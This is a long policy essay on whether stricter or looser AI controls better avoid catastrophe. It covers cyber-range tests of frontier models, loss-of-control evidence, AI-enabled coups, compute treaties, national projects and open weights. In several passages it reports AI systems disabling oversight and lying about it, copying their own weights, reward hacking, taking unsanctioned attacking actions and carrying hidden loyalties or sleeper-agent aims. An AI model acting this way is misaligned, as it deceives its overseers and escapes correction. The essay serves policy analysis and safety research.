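# Choosing AI policy when both too much and too little control risk catastrophe

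## The two catastrophes and what control means

AI policy sets limits on who may build, hold, run or release powerful artificial intelligence. Weak limits could let someone use an AI system to kill very large numbers of people, or let AI systems escape human control altogether. Strong limits could give a government, a company or a small group power over everyone else that nobody can later take back. This choice carries *two-sided risk*, meaning that a move in either direction raises the chance of some catastrophe. In this debate, "control" means the public or collective limits. Engineers also use the word for an operator's hold over its own AI system, which is different because a state could control its AI industry tightly and still lose its hold on the one model it allows.

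One example of control is the power to block a model's release, which US officials and AI companies fought over during 2026. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November of that year and rated it "Critical" for cyberattack capability. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. It is easy to argue that a government should be able to stop such a launch, but the company still has the blocked model, and so may any officials who can ask for it or demand it. The block leaves a few people with an ability that many would otherwise have had, including attackers and the defenders who patch the flaws. Whether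 blocking is a good choice therefore depends on whether the main worry is what strangers will do with the model or what those few people will do.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

*Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It becomes catastrophic when AI replaces the skills and collaborators that such attacks used to need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in his "vulnerable world hypothesis". The spread of the means to attack may be irreversible. Some developers publish *open weights*, a model's learned parameters, so that anyone can run and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that governments asked for at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, points out that nobody can recall those weights afterwards and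 that users can remove the safeguards more easily.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This can happen when developers reward the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

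*Loss of control* is a catastrophe in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. According to Bengio and colleagues, it requires three things: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that provides an opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or an energy grid. Misalignment is the usual explanation for the propensity, though a person could also instruct a system to evade its overseers. The definition includes irreversibility because a system that could copy itself, hide what it was doing and resist shutdown would work against every attempt to regain control.

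The most striking recent evidence on misuse is about hacking and comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government. Zero Energy is AISI's simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it contained no weak path for a model to find. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that it had separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software guarding the individual machines. Each model started on an attacker's machine with a network connection and no login credentials. It was told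 only to recover the scrambled password of the research section's chief administrator account, and with it control of the Windows systems there.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. According to Constantin, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The models also worked in ways AISI had not seen before, forming hypotheses about the hardened services, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools.

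The price is at least as worrying as the success rate, because almost any criminal can afford $168. But AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, and the public gets them with safeguards on. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. The simulated company also had no security staff monitoring its network, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it did not work well with the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. On the other hand, the models might have done better with human guidance or a larger budget. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security firm's separate test on real software and hardware, success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol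 to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" class. So with their safeguards off, these models can cheaply break into a small, decently built network that nobody is watching, but these results don't show that they could bring down a well-staffed bank or a power grid.

How long a block on release would help depends on how quickly others catch up. In a mid-2026 comparison, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the latest jumps in ability. If the gap holds, blocking one company's model would help for roughly half a year before a similar one is free to download, unless the block also covers open models.

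The evidence on loss of control is thinner and harder to interpret. Drawing on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause it. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. One model had copied what the experimenters presented as its own code and weights to a new server. Yet agents in 2025 lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent a cloud computer. Expert opinion ranged from considering the scenario implausible to considering human extinction a real possibility.

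At least one of those reassurances is out of date, because it is no longer fair to say that the best models lose track of long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted more than 42 hours, without human help and without being given a route through the network. However, the length of a run is a poor measure of whether a system could survive outside a test environment while people tried to shut it down.

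*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews the quality of the experiments in 19 studies of eight properties that writers on the subject treat as ingredients of loss of control. Three raters scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to the real world. They rated six properties "weakly plausible": agency, persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception, goal misgeneralisation (the coin problem) and reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies have conflicting results. They rated situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, "weakly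 implausible".

These labels grade the evidence and don't estimate probability, so "weakly plausible" means that supporting experiments exist but have serious flaws. No study scored well on whether its results would apply in the real world. The verdict on situational awareness seems to conflict with Bengio and colleagues' report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. But Uuk and colleagues assessed a broader property, which includes a model's knowledge of its own nature, and they doubt that existing studies can distinguish such knowledge from memorised text. More generous scoring would reverse their verdict. The narrower finding about recognising tests probably matters more to a regulator, because all of a model's other test results are less trustworthy if it can tell when it is being tested.

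The models in that review date from mid-2025 or earlier, and some of the real-world evidence it found missing has since appeared. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach a target through the software or suppliers it depends on. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models. By the definitions above, this is misalignment in a capable hacking system but not loss of control, because AISI caught the behaviour and could analyse it afterwards. Still, it makes the laboratory results harder to dismiss as artefacts of contrived prompts.

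### Power that nobody can take back

*Entrenched concentrated power* is rule by a person or small group that the rest of society can no longer check or remove. Tyrannies have been common in history, and most of them ended. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the next one might not end. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. The paper describes three ways that AI could remove this check if it surpassed the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. It considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the likeliest plotters, and argues that established democracies are also at risk.

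The most direct way is to replace the people who might refuse orders with an AI workforce loyal to one leader. This need not begin as a plot. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The hurried developers train them to follow both the law and the leader, without settling which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. Strikes and civil disobedience become less effective once AI systems can do the strikers' jobs, and in time the leader no longer needs even loyal allies.

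An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing one person's interests. Suppose a chief executive has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI systems, and orders them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models pass the loyalty on to the generation they design, and so on, until a system that has it passes the military's tests and runs its weapons. No other human would need to know. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they get a chance to act on them. This shows that models can conceal their aims, but the claim that a hidden loyalty could be passed down through many generations is still only an argument.

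The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a handful of people hold capabilities that nobody else has. They could use these capabilities to develop weapons without human staff who might blow the whistle, or to hack into robots the state's military has already deployed. They could also use them for political strategy, propaganda and finding gaps in a constitution. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from stepping in.

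These arguments are about future systems. Forethought says the AI it has in mind goes far beyond what existed in April 2025, and the first two dangers also require armies or governments to deploy such systems. There is no evidence for these dangers comparable to AISI's run counts. Exclusive access, however, already exists in a modest form. In the Zero Energy test, OpenAI and AISI could run the models with the cyber safeguards off, which the public cannot do. There are good reasons for that arrangement, but each safeguard that protects the public from misuse also widens the gap between what insiders and outsiders can do, and that gap matters more as the models improve.

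### Why such a regime might last

Regimes usually end because rulers die, heirs want different things, soldiers defect, subjects revolt or rivals invade. *Lock-in* occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes almost permanent. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make extreme lock-in technologically feasible.

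Finnveden and colleagues think institutions staffed by AI systems could pursue the same values for millions of years at least, and plausibly trillions. A dynasty's purposes drift as each generation reinterprets them, whereas computers can copy a detailed record of someone's values exactly and check the copies for errors. AI systems that follow this record could pursue those values competently without ageing or changing their goals. This assumes an institution strong enough to resist outside threats. Forethought suggests that one might arise if very rapid AI progress gave one country dominance over all others, because a coup there would then determine what happens in the rest of the world too.

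There are good reasons to doubt that lock-in is likely. The strongest claims in *AGI and lock-in* are only that it is feasible. The argument also assumes that someone has solved alignment, because a ruler cannot lock in values that the AI systems do not reliably hold. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that a coup relying on deceptively misaligned systems might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. Rivalry is another obstacle, because if several countries have comparable AI, each has to keep changing to keep up. Finally, even an exact record of values will have to be interpreted in situations that its makers never imagined.

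Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of the case in a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed it among the weakest points of the series and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since filled in much of the technical detail, though this does not establish that any one regime would get free of its rivals.

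A regime that lasted a century because its ruler no longer needed soldiers would be catastrophe enough, so for policy the prospect of one lasting trillions of years is a distraction. The possibility of a century-long regime follows from the loyalty argument alone and doesn't require perfect preservation of anything.

### From disclosure to a global halt

Proposals for controlling AI range from asking companies to publish documents to banning whole classes of system. Aguirre (2025) makes one of the stricter proposals in *Keep the Future Human*, which is to prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The table lists six steps in rough order of strictness. *Compute* means the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI models.

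| Measure | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Outsiders learn some of what developers know | A 2025 California law makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| Mandatory testing | Developers must look for named dangers | The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control among four systemic risks to assess |
| Licensing | An authority can refuse permission in advance | Chinese rules require a security assessment and registration before a company offers a public chatbot |
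| Compute monitoring | An authority can see who trains large models | A 2023 US executive order made developers report the largest training runs, until President Trump revoked it in 2025 |
| Single state project | The government holds the most advanced models itself | In 2024 a US congressional commission proposed a programme for AGI on the lines of the Manhattan Project |
| Global halt | Nobody may build past an agreed line | Aguirre's proposal |

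Disclosure and testing produce information, which cannot by itself stop a company from releasing a model. AISI, a research body rather than a regulator, got an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and ran its tests between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model later that month, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Licensing moves the final decision from the company to the state. Compute monitoring covers everyone with enough chips, including those who would never apply for a licence, though it looks milder than licensing because it too produces only information. A strict licensing system or a halt would be hard to enforce without compute monitoring.

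Under a state project, the government owns the AI systems instead of only having the power to block them. A halt is nominally stricter, but if it worked, nobody would have the most dangerous systems. Power over AI could therefore be less concentrated under a halt, at the top of the scale, than under a state project, one step below. That depends on who enforces the halt and whether they secretly exempt themselves.

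"More" and "less" control are therefore crude terms. A licensing board whose refusals a court can overturn may have the same formal power over a company as a single official who can withhold permission without giving reasons, but the two pose very different risks to everyone else. Weak public control can still leave power concentrated. Where the state sets no rules, the head of an AI company decides who may use the strongest models and for what, and Forethought lists company leaders among the likely plotters. Strict control also doesn't guarantee safety from misuse or misalignment. A single secret project might have better security than five competing companies, but fewer outsiders could notice if its engineers misjudged a model.

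Some controls on AI also restrict the people who would normally exercise control. One of Forethought's proposed remedies is a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. This is a strict control on AI, and it would mainly restrain the head of state.

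## How controls on AI can create dangerous power

Most controls on AI would give a head of state more power, because the government would have to decide which systems are dangerous, find out who is building them, and stop them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how this could lead to totalitarianism. Governments that fear bioterrorism or runaway AI might watch their citizens intensively and try to keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority. The result could be a totalitarian regime that the minority's AI systems help to keep in power.

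### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for very strong controls is about technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy. He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that until physicists had done the work.

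The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with one another when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

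Bostrom considers the milder remedies and concludes that none works in general. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the idea, and restricting materials fails when the ingredients are as common as glass. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying. Even halving the number of people who want mass destruction might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might need only one user to cause devastation, or it might need thousands, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude in between as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing users reduces it by less than a third of an order of magnitude, so it would rarely prevent devastation.

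That leaves preventive policing good enough to catch nearly everyone who starts preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to bind states. Policing alone would not be enough, because a government with perfect control over its own citizens would still be tempted to use a new weapon that favoured whoever struck first. Bostrom argues that with both in place, the world could survive most black balls.

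Bostrom illustrates this policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. The example shows why controls on technology are dangerous. The recordings that reveal someone growing a pathogen also reveal who attends an opposition meeting, and the police could raid that meeting as quickly as a laboratory. Whoever writes the list of suspicious activities also decides what everyone else may do. Bostrom's argument supports only a power to suppress what a very large majority condemns, but the system could suppress other activities just as effectively.

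Ordinary AI regulation also needs information, enforcement and a gatekeeper, though on a smaller scale. A licensing office needs reports on what companies are training, penalties for companies that train without a licence, and an official who grants or refuses licences. A government could use the reports to learn which companies are ahead, and aim the penalties at a firm whose owner had criticised the president. The official could grant a licence in return for privileged access to the model. Regulators of medicines can abuse their position in similar ways, but the post of AI gatekeeper is much more attractive to someone who wants to rule, because advanced AI might help them stay in office and a drug licence wouldn't.

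Bostrom claims that the hypothesis gives a reason to favour more surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not judge whether more of either would be good on balance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Critics sometimes read his paper as a call for universal surveillance, and its list of policy implications encourages that reading, but he also names several dangers of such controls. Despots could use better social control to protect themselves from rebellion, and a world government that fell to a pernicious ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

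The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had said little about the downsides of stronger governance because they were already well known. Hanson thought that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in future conditions should look for new harms too. He also doubted the common belief that small groups can do more and more damage, because he had never seen a data series showing it for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had compared the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Hanson also feared that extreme cases make bad policy, because it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more governance against an unlikely one that calls for less.

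Hanson's evidence on the trend is now eight years old. In British tests, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened company network for $168, which is at least one data point against him, though a break-in is far less serious than mass killing. His complaint that the search is one-sided still holds. Work on AI-enabled coups has begun to fill that gap, but it has focused mostly on what rulers could do with AI, and much less on what they could do with AI regulation.

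Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a more political objection. They call the harm that a response to danger can do "response risk", and they think Bostrom's remedy has a lot of it. They see little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the main creators of catastrophic technologies are militaries, huge technology firms and powerful states, which often run the surveillance as well. The terrorism record counts less against Bostrom's remedy than it seems to, because he has in mind near-total coverage, which no democracy has tried. But the concern about who runs the surveillance applies fully to AI, since they would probably include the companies and governments that own the strongest models.

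Surveillance might create some of the people it is supposed to catch. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims into people who want everything destroyed. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so this is a conjecture unsupported by measurements. He would rather map which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies, so that governments know where the danger lies before they increase oversight. Cremer and Kemp think bans on particular technologies are more realistic than Bostrom allows, and cite a 1976 convention against weather warfare that seems to have curtailed research on it. But a ban on advanced AI would need inspectors because the technology is so profitable.

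### Control over the world's chips

Chips are the obvious thing for those inspectors to count. Barnett and Scher (2025) give three reasons in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, large numbers of them are easy to detect and count, and the supply chain is concentrated. A government could therefore watch data centres and leave people's homes alone.

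*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by someone who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, argues that slowing AI through severe controls would be far more dangerous than it sounds. The essay responds to people who leave out how AI would be slowed down when they present AI policy as a choice between a large risk of extinction and a delay that hardly matters on a cosmic scale. Whoever controlled the world's compute would have great power, because the controls would have to be severe and so much depends on compute. Such a regime could turn into a permanent authoritarian society. This is more likely while democracies are backsliding, because leaders can then more easily abuse the controls to stay in power. The author thinks the result could be worse than no future at all, and that severe controls would probably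 create more risk than they removed.

Supporters of compute control often answer that the world already controls uranium without becoming a tyranny. In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check that it goes to power stations without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. A chip is more like the electricity. It can train a dangerous model, analyse a hospital's scans or translate a newspaper, and an inspector can't tell which without learning something about what the customer is computing. The author spent many months looking for a technical method that would detect only the dangerous uses and keep the rest private, and concluded that there is probably none. The essay accepts lighter measures, such as some export controls and rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

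Barnett and Scher propose something close to what the essay warns against. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and they expect the world to need it for a halt that could last decades. They partly concede the point about uranium, writing that AI may need more monitoring than other technologies because its infrastructure has many other uses and it may be hard to tell dangerous activity from benign. They also accept that someone could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends. But they argue that a treaty with the same obligations for every member carries less of this risk than other ways of reaching a halt, especially a halt that the United States imposes after winning a race. They see no safe path through superintelligence without some coordinated control.

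The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) shows how intrusive such controls could be. It would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take roughly two to four years to reach the banned level, but only a week or two to reach the level that needs approval. The cap on unmonitored chips would therefore make the ban enforceable, but people with small clusters could still exceed the lower limit without approval and go undetected.

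The draft treaty would not restrict laptops, phones or small clusters, and people could keep using existing models. So the essay exaggerates, at least for this treaty, when it warns of a large intrusion into the privacy and freedom of all people and industries. But the controls would probably have to grow, because developers need fewer chips to reach a given ability as algorithms improve. Barnett and Scher expect that governments may have to monitor more compute for that reason. To slow such improvements, the treaty also restricts research, and it relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check that scientists comply. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and power consumption. A government could use these powers for other purposes, and some might welcome an internationally approved reason to question their scientists.

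The treaty's Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, partly so that it could change the rules quickly. Each would have good reason to catch the other cheating but little reason to protect the other's citizens, so equal obligations between states do little for people who fear their own government. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that security in the name of humanity may in practice mean a global security elite working within existing hierarchies. They were writing about existential risk in general, but their description fits a two-member council that decides what everyone may compute.

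However, a halt that worked would stop everyone, including rulers, from building the AI that could make a regime permanent. Without AI to replace soldiers and officials, an authoritarian government would still depend on people who could refuse its orders. The essay does not explain in detail what would make its authoritarian society permanent without such AI. The worst outcome is a halt whose enforcers secretly exempt themselves, because they would then have both the monitoring system and the only advanced AI.

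Barnett and Scher rated four scenarios on their risk of each kind of catastrophe. In the last scenario, the United States and China hold back each other's AI by threatening to sabotage it.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light government regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
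| Threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These judgments come from two advocates of a halt and assume that countries agree to it and comply. Even so, the two advocates give a halt the same rating for lock-in as light regulation. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think their treaty would carry less authoritarian risk than the current course, though they admit it would create some. Neither paper gives a probability for that risk. The case for a halt therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks superintelligence is to escape control otherwise, and someone who thinks this unlikely has little reason to accept the monitoring.

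### One national project or several

A government that could not get a treaty might instead merge its AI companies into one project, or close all but the leading one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) examines how this would affect racing, security against theft and the concentration of power. "Western" in the title mostly means American.

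A single project would end the race between American companies, which gives each of them a reason to neglect safety. But regulation could also slow that race, and competition has some good effects, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling all the chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the American models. Politicians who had set up the project to beat China might also find it hard to pause.

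It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target and might provoke stronger and earlier attacks. Forethought suggests that merging projects is more likely to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources for a serious attempt to steal them and would have even more reason to try. The government could also require strong security from several companies, or provide it, without merging them.

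The effect on power is the clearest of the three. A single project would have no rival with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best systems to itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them, and the rest of the world would have worse AI. It would work more closely with the president, who has limited time and can deal with one project more easily than with five. A secret loyalty would probably be easier to build into its systems, because fewer independent experts could find it. The project's founders could write in checks and balances, or let many companies adapt and sell its models. But a later leader could drop these policies more easily than if the project needed them to survive commercially.

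Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad" because of the power it would concentrate. They are very uncertain about this, but more confident that nobody should be very sure merging would be good. They also think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. One design they suggest would limit the central project to basic training and safety tests, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies.

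One objection to having several projects is that each one is another chance to build a disastrous system. If each of five projects had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 23 per cent. More projects also make theft easier, because a thief needs only the worst-defended of five comparable models. The calculation overstates the case for merging, because companies use similar methods and tend to make the same mistakes. A single project with no outsiders checking its work might also have a much higher chance of disaster than 5 per cent. Even so, competition between projects adds a risk that good regulation would have to offset.

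A deeper objection is that rule by a small group of humans is a danger only if the AI obeys them. Forethought acknowledges that it puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many others do, and that it has not modelled the trade-off. Someone who thinks misalignment is the likely outcome would give much more weight to anything that reduced racing. But Barnett and Scher, who are far more worried about misalignment, still rate a national project as high-risk on everything except misuse, because they expect it to race China to superintelligence. Both those who fear misalignment and those who fear concentrated power therefore have reasons to oppose a national project that races China.

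### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads control that a national project would concentrate. No official or company can later cut users off, which makes it harder for a would-be ruler to get the exclusive access they need. But publication also gives the same abilities to people who want to cause mass harm, and the developer cannot exclude them.

Barnett and Scher expect that under light regulation companies will openly release highly capable models, drastically increasing the risk of large attacks, for example with biological weapons. They are pessimistic about offsetting this risk through heavy investment in defensive technology, as some people hope to do, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. The balance may be better for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It is therefore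 more useful to judge open weights separately for each ability than to judge them in general.

Release also affects which controls remain possible. Releasing a model that can help with AI research increases the number of groups that could build the next one, and all of them would have to take part in a halt. Barnett and Scher ask how far capabilities can spread before an Off Switch becomes unworkable. A government that wants to restrict a model has to watch only one developer before release, but afterwards it would have to search private computers across the world for copies, which is much closer to Bostrom's panopticon. People who fear surveillance therefore have a reason to support some limits on release, even though those limits let someone else decide what the developer may release.

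Open models spread power after a delay. The British institute found that they lag four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. If that lag holds for other abilities, open release means a company can keep an ability to itself for only about half a year. This helps against a slow accumulation of power, but it might not stop a group that needed only a few weeks to act. Attackers would have to wait about as long for the same abilities, which gives defenders some time to prepare.

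The draft treaty would end this catch-up. Scher and colleagues estimate that two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times as much computation, respectively, as the treaty would allow for a new model. People could keep using the copies they had, but nobody could legally train successors on that scale. Governments and companies could also keep the stronger closed models they already owned, so a halt today would preserve part of the current gap between insiders and everyone else.

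Some policies fall between secrecy and publication. Forethought proposes making the leading company sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The company could also be required to sell other AI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Either rule would spread power among more organisations without giving dangerous abilities to everyone. But somebody would still decide who may buy, and the public would depend on that decision.

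### How weak control can concentrate power

Those proposals would control a company to stop it from becoming too powerful. Without any controls, one developer might win the race outright. Once AI systems can do AI research, the leader can use its models to build better models, and a small lead can grow quickly. If automation made research ten times faster, a rival six months behind would be five years behind, measured at the old pace. Forethought is very concerned that the leader could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, but thinks that outside oversight and compulsory sharing could make the risk very low. These rules would have to be in force before the lead grew, since a company with a decisive advantage could probably ignore them.

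Competition might prevent this if the leading companies stayed closely matched, or if research ran into limits that more AI workers could not overcome. Even then, weak control might not last. Barnett and Scher think light regulation is untenable because governments will want a larger role once private companies' models matter for national security. An unprepared government might then take over the leading company without time to design the checks that a national project would need.

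A disaster could have the same effect much faster. Bostrom thinks that if terrorists had destroyed a few great cities with easily made nuclear weapons, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and most people would want the panopticon urgently. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to disasters by using emergency powers to reassert their authority and escape scrutiny. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This finding is a correlation, and an AI attack would differ from an earthquake, but it is evidence against the assumption that giving governments more emergency powers at least saves lives.

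If a smaller AI disaster occurs, Barnett and Scher hope it could serve as a warning and persuade governments to halt development. They want emergency plans ready so that the response deals with the whole danger and not only the latest incident. But the public fear that would make a halt possible would also make it easier for a leader to demand unchecked powers. Someone who cares mainly about liberty therefore has a reason to want modest controls early, if those controls would make the disaster less likely. If the disaster happened anyway, however, the emergency government would inherit those controls.

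## Weighing the two risks by expected loss

The standard way to decide how strict controls on AI should be is to minimise expected loss. For each policy, a decision-maker multiplies the chance of each catastrophe by how bad it would be and adds the two products, then picks the policy with the smallest total.

Let x stand for how strict the controls are, from 0 (none) to 1 (the strictest policy on offer). P_c(x) is the chance of a catastrophe from weak control, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down, and it falls as x rises. P_t(x) is the chance of entrenched concentrated power, and it rises with x. The weight k measures how bad entrenched power would be compared with the other catastrophe, so k = 2 means twice as bad. Total expected loss is then:

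R(x) = P_c(x) + k·P_t(x)

The slope of R is P_c′(x) + k·P_t′(x), where the dash marks the rate of change as x increases. At a minimum between the two extremes the slope is zero, which gives:

−P_c′(x) = k·P_t′(x)

The left side is the risk that slightly stricter control would remove, and the right side is the weighted risk that it would add. A government should keep tightening control until the two are equal. Expected loss is lowest at that point if each further step of control removes less risk than the step before and adds more.

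This condition depends on how much each risk changes with the level of control, not on how large either risk is. Someone could think AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and still favour light rules because they think no available rule would change that chance.

As an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe from weak control is P_c(x) = 0.30e^(−3x), which falls from 30 per cent with no controls to about 1.5 per cent under the strictest ones. Suppose the chance of entrenched power is P_t(x) = 0.20x², which rises from zero to 20 per cent. The condition becomes 0.90e^(−3x) = 0.40kx. Solving it by trial and error gives a best x of about 0.50 when k = 1 and about 0.37 when k = 2. With k = 1, the best policy has a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe from weak control and a 5 per cent chance of entrenched power. These add up to 11.7 percentage points, compared with 30 for no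 controls and 21.5 for the strictest.

Being wrong about k by a factor of two raises the expected loss only slightly here. If k is really 2 and the government chooses x = 0.50, its expected loss is 0.167 instead of 0.154. Bigger mistakes matter much more, because the best x is about 0.15 if k is 10, and the strictest policy is best if k is below about 0.11.

R also leaves out everything else people want from AI, such as new medicines. If stricter control delayed these benefits, including them would lower the best x.

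### When a halfway policy is a mistake

In the invented formula, the first small step of control barely raises P_t, so some control is always worthwhile. Real controls may raise it much more from the start, because a register of advanced chips, a staff of inspectors and a legal power to shut down data centres might be most of what a would-be ruler needs, even if the first government uses them gently.

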